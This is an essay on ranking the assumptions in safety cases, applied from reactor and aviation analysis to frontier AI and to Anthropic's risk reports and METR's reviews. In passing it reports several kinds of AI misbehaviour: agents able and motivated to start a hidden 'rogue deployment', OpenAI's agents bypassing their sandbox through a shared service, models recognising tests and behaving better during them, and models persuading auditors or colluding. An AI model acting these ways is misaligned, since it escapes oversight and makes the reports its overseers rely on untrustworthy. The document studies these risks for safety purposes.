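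The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure elsewhere in the August report. For eleven months, until April 2026, filters meant to stop models from helping to build biological weapons did not run on these contractor chats. The threat was different, but the lapse shows why a safety case should not assume that a safeguard is running.

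Anthropic also had the transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's incident with Mythos 5, but had not reviewed them when it published the August report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) still listed that review as future work in September. The transcripts bear directly on the claim that known misalignment would do little harm, and reading them would have taken little effort.

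### METR's October review and ranking by removal

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) give METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

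These two judgements are compatible, because a reviewer can doubt that a model is well aligned and still think it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe.

METR's reasoning amounts to ranking assumptions by removal, though it did not publish a ranked list. The reviewer removes one assumption at a time and checks whether the conclusion still holds. If METR's agreement depends mainly on limited capability, it could give up much of its trust in training and safeguards and still rate the risk as low, but it could not give up the capability assumption so easily. The NRC's test for a key assumption is similar, but reactor analysts can recalculate the risk with a model, while METR had to rely on judgement.

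The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe during the period covered is 0.001. If it is capable, the chance that it would try is 0.1, and if it tries, the chance that the safeguards would fail is 0.3. The reviewer accepts a "low" rating if the overall chance, which is the product of these three factors, is below 0.002. Removing a support means setting its factor to 1.

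| Support removed | Calculation | Chance of catastrophe | Still "low"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.00003 | Yes |
| Training | 0.001 × 1 × 0.3 | 0.0003 | Yes |
| Safeguards | 0.001 × 0.1 × 1 | 0.0001 | Yes |
| Training and safeguards | 0.001 × 1 × 1 | 0.001 | Yes |
| Limited capability | 1 × 0.1 × 0.3 | 0.03 | No |

Limited capability ranks first because it is the only support whose removal changes the rating. Training and safeguards still matter because together they reduce the risk by a factor of about 33, and they would be the only supports left if the capability assumption failed.

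The figures treat the three supports as independent, which is optimistic. A model with strong covert capabilities could behave well in assessments and also avoid the monitors, so the supports share the assumption that it lacks them. In the example, removing that assumption would mean raising all three factors at once. Mowshowitz makes a related objection to Anthropic's claim that safeguards would be somewhat likely to contain unknown pervasive misalignment. If such misalignment exists, it has already escaped detection, so there is less reason to expect the remaining safeguards to catch it.

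We cannot rank the assumption that no pathway is missing by removing it, and the same is true in reactor analysis. Mowshowitz argues that ruling out Anthropic's eight pathways provides little evidence about a ninth, because the company had considered defences against those eight specifically.

### How quickly the capability assumption is changing

Limited capability was already part of METR's reason for agreement in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered the much weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's first *Risk Report*, of February 2026, also explicitly claimed limited capability.

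The assumption has since become weaker. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without people's knowledge. Starting one is still far from causing a catastrophe, but a safety case can no longer assume that the models would fail to start one, so it has to rely more on their inability to complete the later steps.

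In November METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The work took about 11 weeks and included internal test scores, surveys and about 15 staff interviews. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the findings at length. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

METR estimated that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about 2 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. It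 found no significant bottleneck likely to stop progress within 12 months, although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

Anthropic had given a lower estimate in August. According to a news story on the trading platform Webull, the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress, caused by AI automating AI research, as an early warning. The company was also less confident than before, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that they no longer registered improvements in the models.

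In May, METR found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research (METR, 2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November estimate, METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR also found that the public August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

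None of this directly measures whether a model could hide a harmful plan or carry one out. Deception and long-term strategy are harder to score than well-specified tasks, and ability in them could grow more slowly or more quickly than ability on those tasks. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly as models get larger. The acceleration therefore shortens the time for which anyone should rely on an old check of the capability assumption, though it doesn't prove the assumption false.

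### Why the ranking needs an expiry date

An assumption about hydrogen at Hanford could stay in a register for years while the chemistry of the waste changed little, but an assumption about what "our models" cannot do refers to different models every few months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September and Model 4 in September or October. METR's October review appeared 97 days after the date that the August report covered. If progress had doubled in speed, those 97 days would have included roughly six months of progress at the earlier pace.

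The ranking could be used to set an expiry date for an assumption. In the invented figures, a reviewer who trusts only the assumption of limited capability can accept a chance of up to 0.002 that the model is capable of causing a catastrophe. The current chance is 0.001, so the assumption expires after one doubling, which would take six months at one pace and three months at twice that pace.

If further work verified the figures for training and safeguards, the reviewer could accept a capability chance of about 0.067, which is six doublings away. Reaching it would take about three years at the slower pace and 18 months at the faster one. The real gain would probably be smaller, since more capable models may also be better at recognising tests and avoiding monitors. Checking these two lower-ranked supports would still give the project more time, but the work has to begin before the capability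 assumption expires. If the work takes nine months and the assumption lasts three, the conclusion will lack adequate support for six months.

Anthropic's policy already includes something like a review date. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes a commitment to publish a risk report every three to six months. But a fixed interval allows more change between reports as development speeds up. At double the earlier pace, three to six months contains as much progress as six to 12 months did before.

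Expiry can also depend on events. In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) set conditions under which its assessment would apply to later models, and it found that some newer models were not covered. The April 2026 report included a section on observations that could change the assessment. Anthropic also reviews new models before using them widely inside the company, and for Model 2 this included limited use in better-controlled settings first. The early review is much shorter than a full risk report and relies mostly on evidence from earlier versions of the model, so it can trigger a new assessment but cannot replace one.

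Test scores can also trigger a new assessment. CoBench, one of Anthropic's tests, tests whether models can find the root causes of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Mythos 5 scored 50.3% and Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic considers a score of roughly 85% to be the level of a model that could fully substitute for its research staff, about 22 percentage points above Model 2's score. A developer could require a new assessment well before a model reaches that level. CoBench measures research ability, so the assumption about covert behaviour would need a separate trigger.

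### Anthropic's reply and the withheld evidence

Anthropic largely agreed with the November findings in its published response. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. On 10 November, the company said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

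The exchange over the October review was more limited. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after the company's feedback and kept all their conclusions.

In November, by contrast, Anthropic redacted a report of about 100 pages, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious reason to withhold the methods behind the acceleration, but a weaker reason to withhold how confident a reader should be in each conclusion, since METR could often state that without revealing any method.

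Outsiders can examine the published benchmark trend. They cannot check METR's analysis of the bottlenecks or weigh the evidence on what is causing the acceleration, so they cannot work out for themselves how soon the capability assumption should expire. They also cannot fully check the safeguards. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public August report led Jurkovic and colleagues to believe Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

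In both reviews, METR reached a less favourable view than the public August report, on monitoring in one and on the pace of progress in the other. An outsider who ranked the assumptions using only that report would probably have been too confident in the safeguards and set the expiry date too late. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions in November and whether its findings depended on them. It would also help if reviewers could state whether the withheld evidence makes each major assumption more or less credible.

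## What the cases share, and whether the ranking can work for AI

The table compares the main cases by what people ranked, how they measured it and what the ranking missed.

| Case | What people ranked | Measure | Were barriers explicit? | Did likelihood count? | What the ranking missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford | Design assumptions | Effect on a calculated result, or severity of the accident | Partly: severity set the number of barriers | No, once the project dropped its frequency targets | That the purge and the filters both relied on cooling |
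| Rolls-Royce SMR | Nothing, according to the published account | None | No | No | Which entries the main barriers depend on |
| US reactor guidance | Assumptions in the risk model | Calculated risk with the dependent events set to failed | Yes | Only in deciding which alternatives were credible | Anything outside the model |
| Ferry terminal | Assumptions in a risk assessment | Belief in deviation, sensitivity and knowledge | No | Yes | The order of some classes |
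| Flooded reactor | Ten assumptions | Margin minus believed deviation, with a knowledge score | Only as events in the model | Yes | Any route for water outside the model, and the loss of a single barrier |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Faults | Severity if pilots respond as expected | No: the grade already included the pilots' response | Only as a limit on the fault's frequency | The assumption about pilots |
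| Cyber misuse case | Doubts | Probability plus gain in confidence, divided by effort | Partly | Yes | How much harm would follow |
| AI cyber tests | Nothing in public before the incidents | Barriers lost, counted afterwards | Only afterwards | No | The isolation assumption |
| Anthropic's risk report | Supports for the conclusion | Whether the conclusion survives without each one | Partly | By judgement | Pathways beyond the eight listed |

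Most of these gaps come from what people put on the list rather than how they scored it. A better scoring formula would not have led Boeing to list the pilots' response as something to check, or connected the cooling at Hanford to the air filters. The cyber misuse score is an exception.

### What a missing pathway does to the order

In the three-barrier example from reactor analysis, assumption 3 came last because its failure only weakens barrier Z. Harm then occurs 0.00003 times a year, compared with 0.001 if either of the other two assumptions is false. Suppose the failure of assumption 3 also opens an unlisted pathway to harm that bypasses all three barriers. Harm through this pathway adds to the 0.00003, so assumption 3 overtakes the other two once the pathway causes harm more than 0.00097 times a year, or about once in 1,030 years. If the pathway starts from the same initiating event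 as the listed pathways, which occurs once in ten years, it has to lead to harm in only about one event in 100.

Checking the listed figures would not reveal the mistake, because they are all correct. More precise failure rates for X, Y and Z would only make people more confident in the wrong order.

In this example, the ranking reverses more easily when it accounts for how likely each assumption is to be false. In the earlier figures, that chance was 50% for assumption 3 and 20% for assumption 2. Taking one false assumption at a time, assumption 3 ranks first once the pathway's frequency exceeds about 0.00038 a year.

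The order changes because the pathway depends on only one of the assumptions. A pathway that was always open would add the same amount to every row and not change the order. But if its frequency were 0.01 a year, the failure of assumption 1 or 2 would raise the total risk by only about 10%, so the project could verify all three assumptions and still face nearly the same danger.

Counting lost barriers also initially ranks assumption 3 last, with a score of zero. Once somebody notices the pathway, the score rises to three without anyone having to estimate a frequency. Until then, the count is as wrong as the calculation. OpenAI's agents found a bypass of this kind in the shared software service they used to get around the sandbox.

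### Testing frontier AI against the conditions

A ranking by consequence needs a list of the pathways to harm, barriers that analysts can identify, and known dependencies between them. It also needs a limit on how bad the harm can be and a system that stays the same long enough for engineers to use the ranking.

The list of pathways is the weakest point for frontier AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that analysts can often specify and bound the ways a system fails in nuclear power and aerospace, but not in the open-ended settings where general-purpose models work. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and argues that probabilistic reasoning loses much of its meaning when nobody can even list the relevant events.

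*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* gives a concrete example. Google DeepMind had argued that a misaligned model would need both awareness of its situation and the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for severe harm that had needed no stealth and found the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. Their other example, a faulty code release that cost the trading firm Knight Capital over $460 million in 45 minutes, falls below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike outage is enough to show that the list was too short. The reviewers also described how a model could weaken a company's safety systems and a later model could exploit the weakness.

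Developers' own policies do little to fill this gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' published policies on 65 criteria, and none scored above 10% for having a process to find new kinds of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that focusing on what models can do may obscure how configuration and access shape the risk. The open connection in Anthropic's tests, for example, was a configuration error.

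Barriers are easier to identify, because a network block, a classifier, a monitor and a shutdown procedure each have a recognisable job. Training a model to behave well is harder to treat as a barrier, because nobody can inspect the result directly. Even the recognisable barriers have vague requirements. Stelling and colleagues found that no company came close to setting measurable thresholds for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum rate at which users can get round them. Without a threshold, an analyst cannot say when a false assumption has degraded a barrier too far.

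### Safeguards that share assumptions

Much less is known about how AI safeguards depend on one another. Dung and Mai (2025) illustrate why this matters in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, using ten safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, it is still 0.1, so nine of the techniques add no protection.

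Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback from people, another AI, or a weaker supervisor. A fourth, representation engineering, adjusts a model's internal representations directly. In debate, AI systems argue before a human judge. In iterated amplification, people split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AIs. The last, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it.

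Each failure condition has a matching assumption that it will not arise, so the results also show how many barriers depend on each assumption. The last column covers the three feedback methods and representation engineering. Dung and Mai consider these four methods largely compatible with one another and with current training.

| Assumption | Techniques that depend on it, out of 7 | Out of the 4 that fit current training |
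|---|---|---|
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations | 6 | 4 |
| Strong deceptive tendencies do not emerge early in training | 4 | 4 |
| Capabilities do not become extreme or jump suddenly | 4 | 3 |
| Training on a narrow task does not cause broad misbehaviour | 4 | 3 |
| Judging an answer is much easier than producing it | 4 | 3 |
| AI systems do not collude | 3 | 2 |
| Developers will accept the technique's cost | 2 | 0 |

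The first assumption has the highest count in both columns, though it is tied in the second. The counts exclude three entries that Dung and Mai marked as unclear. Their text and table also differ on iterated amplification and Scientist AI. Using the text would raise the counts for deception and capability jumps to five and for collusion to four, but the first assumption would still lead.

Dung and Mai stress that their analysis is exploratory. They call something a failure mode if it gives a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, so two techniques that share a failure mode won't necessarily fail together. They also left out monitoring and safety testing. The count is still a reasonable guide to what to study first, and it suggests that a developer who already uses two feedback methods would gain little protection from a third.

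### Severity without a ceiling

Developers put numbers on severe harm. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of attack, while OpenAI's is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. These figures give the minimum for severe harm, but ranking assumptions by consequence also requires an upper limit.

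In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite. Every assumption connected to that outcome would then tie for first. They turn to the British principle of making risk "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer may stop once further reduction would cost grossly more than it gains. This does not solve the problem, because no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to preventing an infinite harm.

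Reactor analysts avoid the problem more simply, by comparing core damage frequencies without putting a value on core damage. If several assumptions could lead to the same catastrophe, they can be ranked by how much each one raises its probability, because the size of the catastrophe cancels out. This works only within one class of outcome, so it can't be used to compare a small chance of extinction with a large chance of a power cut.

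The remaining condition is stability, which frontier AI meets poorly, as the need for an expiry date already shows. The reviewers of the DeepMind case add that the developer is working to add many of the abilities that could undermine the case's argument, because situational awareness also makes a product more useful.

### Borrowing hazard analysis from other industries

If missing pathways are the main problem, a systematic search for them should help. Engineers in aviation, rail and car making use a four-stage method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for ways that control over a process can become unsafe, even when every component works as designed.

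1. Name the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Map who or what controls each process, and what feedback they receive.
3. For each control action, ask whether it would be dangerous if it were missing, wrong, badly timed or too long or short.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action, including false assumptions.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside a company and might leak its code. One unsafe action was a late shutdown, which could happen if managers put research deadlines ahead of security. Another was a human auditor approving malicious work after the agent had won the auditor over. The analysis therefore produced both a pathway and an entry for the register, the unstated assumption that auditors resist manipulation.

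Mylius recorded which hazards each unsafe action could lead to, so a team can start with the actions that could lead to the hazard it fears most. Counting the hazards linked to each action would be less useful, because the counts are similar. Of the four actions Mylius examined closely, the auditor's mistake is linked to 10 of the 18 hazards, and the other three, including the late shutdown, are each linked to 12. The team has to order the actions by deciding which losses matter most.

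Evidence that STPA finds more than other methods is limited. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is a weak test, and Mylius accepts that another systematic method might have found the same causes. STPA also covers only the interactions that analysts draw on their map. The effort it takes seems manageable, however. In a Google pilot on the reliability of online services, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and fixing them would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

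Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start hazard analysis much earlier. They object that most AI safety cases argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong with it. Aircraft are safe because engineers reduced the chance of harm throughout the design, and a successful test flight is only part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues propose keeping a hazard log from the start of development until the system is retired. A team could attach its assumptions to the entries in such a log. Their worked example shows the format, but it covers only two hazardous events, deception by the model and help with weapons of mass destruction, so a team would still need a fuller list of hazards.

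Little of this information is public. Stelling and colleagues scored companies on whether they state the assumptions that their protections against loss of control depend on. Google DeepMind got 50%, for acknowledging that such assumptions exist, and 10 of the 12 companies got 10% or less. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models. The study covers only published policies, so companies may keep better records internally, and some policies have changed since. But an outsider who wanted to rank a developer's assumptions would usually have to work out what they are first.

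### The case for a rough order, and the case against

An incomplete list can still support some comparisons, a few of which need no probabilities. Suppose one false assumption disables a monitor and a network block, while another disables only the monitor. The first is at least as serious as the second, whatever the failure rates, as long as losing a barrier never makes the system safer and neither assumption opens a new pathway. In the three-barrier example, this reasoning ranks assumption 2, which disables Y and Z, above assumption 3, which weakens Z. It cannot rank assumptions 1 and 2 against each other because they affect different barriers.

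Narrow uses of AI also have fewer pathways to harm. If an agent can change a product only by submitting code for review, engineers can follow each route from a bad change to an injured person. In their August 2026 trial with an imaginary robotics company, Barrett and colleagues place such a deployment in the same category as most new safety-critical engineering. Systems in this category do not exist yet but are of a known kind, and regulators often license them using evidence from predecessors and components. Barrett and colleagues put superintelligence in a separate category, where neither the answer nor the argument can draw on experience.

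Other fields also have to work with unprecedented events. *Dark Speculation* notes that US insurers have to estimate losses from terrorist attacks that have never happened. For AI, Jackson and colleagues describe an adaptation of reactor risk assessment that traces how a system's abilities could lead to harm and reports risk in broad bands, along with the assumptions behind them. These bands may be precise enough to decide what to check next month.

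The strongest objection concerns the evidence, because a model that can recognize tests could behave better during them than in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models studied distinguish internally between test prompts and ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple detector reading a model's internal activity would pick out the test more than 70% of the time.

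That does not prove that models do so. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. The assumption that test behaviour predicts real behaviour therefore deserves an early check. Much of the evidence for the other assumptions depends on it, so if it is false, many estimates of their likelihood will be wrong in the same direction. Researchers with access to a model's internals can partly test it by altering the model's internal activity so that it treats a test as real use.

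A different problem is that changes in a model's capabilities can add assumptions to a safety case, even if nobody changes the safeguards. A human auditor may be an independent barrier against a model that argues badly, but once a model can persuade people, that barrier depends on the assumption that the model won't persuade the auditor.

These objections are stronger against using a ranking to dismiss assumptions than against using it to decide which to check first. A team that starts with the wrong assumptions loses time, but if it treats low-ranked assumptions as safe, it may never look for the pathway that would have moved one of them to the top.

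### Fallbacks when the full ranking is out of reach

The quickest substitute is to count barriers, which would have ranked isolation first in the AI cyber tests. The count produces many ties, so it works best as a first sort, with a note of which barriers would remain.

Ranking by the worst credible outcome needs even less information. It resembles the UK regulator's draft advice to concentrate on the hazard where the risk is poorly known. Deciding what is credible is difficult, as the unexpected violence of the Buncefield explosion showed. With general-purpose AI, many assumptions may also lead to the same worst outcome and so tie. The car industry's safety standard further separates cases by how exposed people are to a hazard and how easily someone could control it. The reviewers of the DeepMind case applied these criteria to the whole system and judged it likely to be highly critical.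 Applying them to each assumption could break some of the ties.

A team with little confidence in its numbers can report a range of ranks. Suppose barrier X in the three-barrier example fails on between one in 100 and one in ten demands, and the bypass behind assumption 3 occurs between zero and 0.01 times a year. The table ranks each assumption by how often harm would occur if it were false.

| Assumption | Ranks using the listed pathways only | Ranks if the bypass may exist |
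|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 to 3 |

Assumption 2 always ranks first or second, so checking it early is a safe choice. Assumption 3 could rank anywhere, so it makes sense to find out whether the bypass exists before refining any other figure. However, the range depends on somebody having thought of the bypass. If nobody had, a team would report the middle column, which looks far more certain than it should.

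The most demanding fallback is to restrict the deployment until engineers can list the pathways. Barrett and colleagues began their trial with a proposal to use an AI model throughout the company and found serious doubts they could not resolve. They then narrowed the proposal to a coding agent for the product team and added controls on its code. The safety claim would cover three months, and a new version of the model would need fresh validation before it could change the product's code again. After these changes, a safety case looked feasible.

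The trial did not show that the restricted system was safe. The team had also replaced the decision to deploy with a decision to invest in more controls and evidence, which is much easier to justify. The team did not settle whether the four properties meant to protect the code had a common failure mode, and graded that doubt as high. Restricting the system also adds the assumption that staff will keep to the permitted uses, and the team noted that forbidden use might go undetected.

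A developer that sells a general-purpose model cannot restrict it to one team. DeepMind's argument relied on oversight inside Google, which customers do not get with the model. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend that developers supply the conditions under which their safety claims hold, as makers of railway and car components do. Each customer could then check the conditions that depend on its own staff and systems, which the developer cannot verify.
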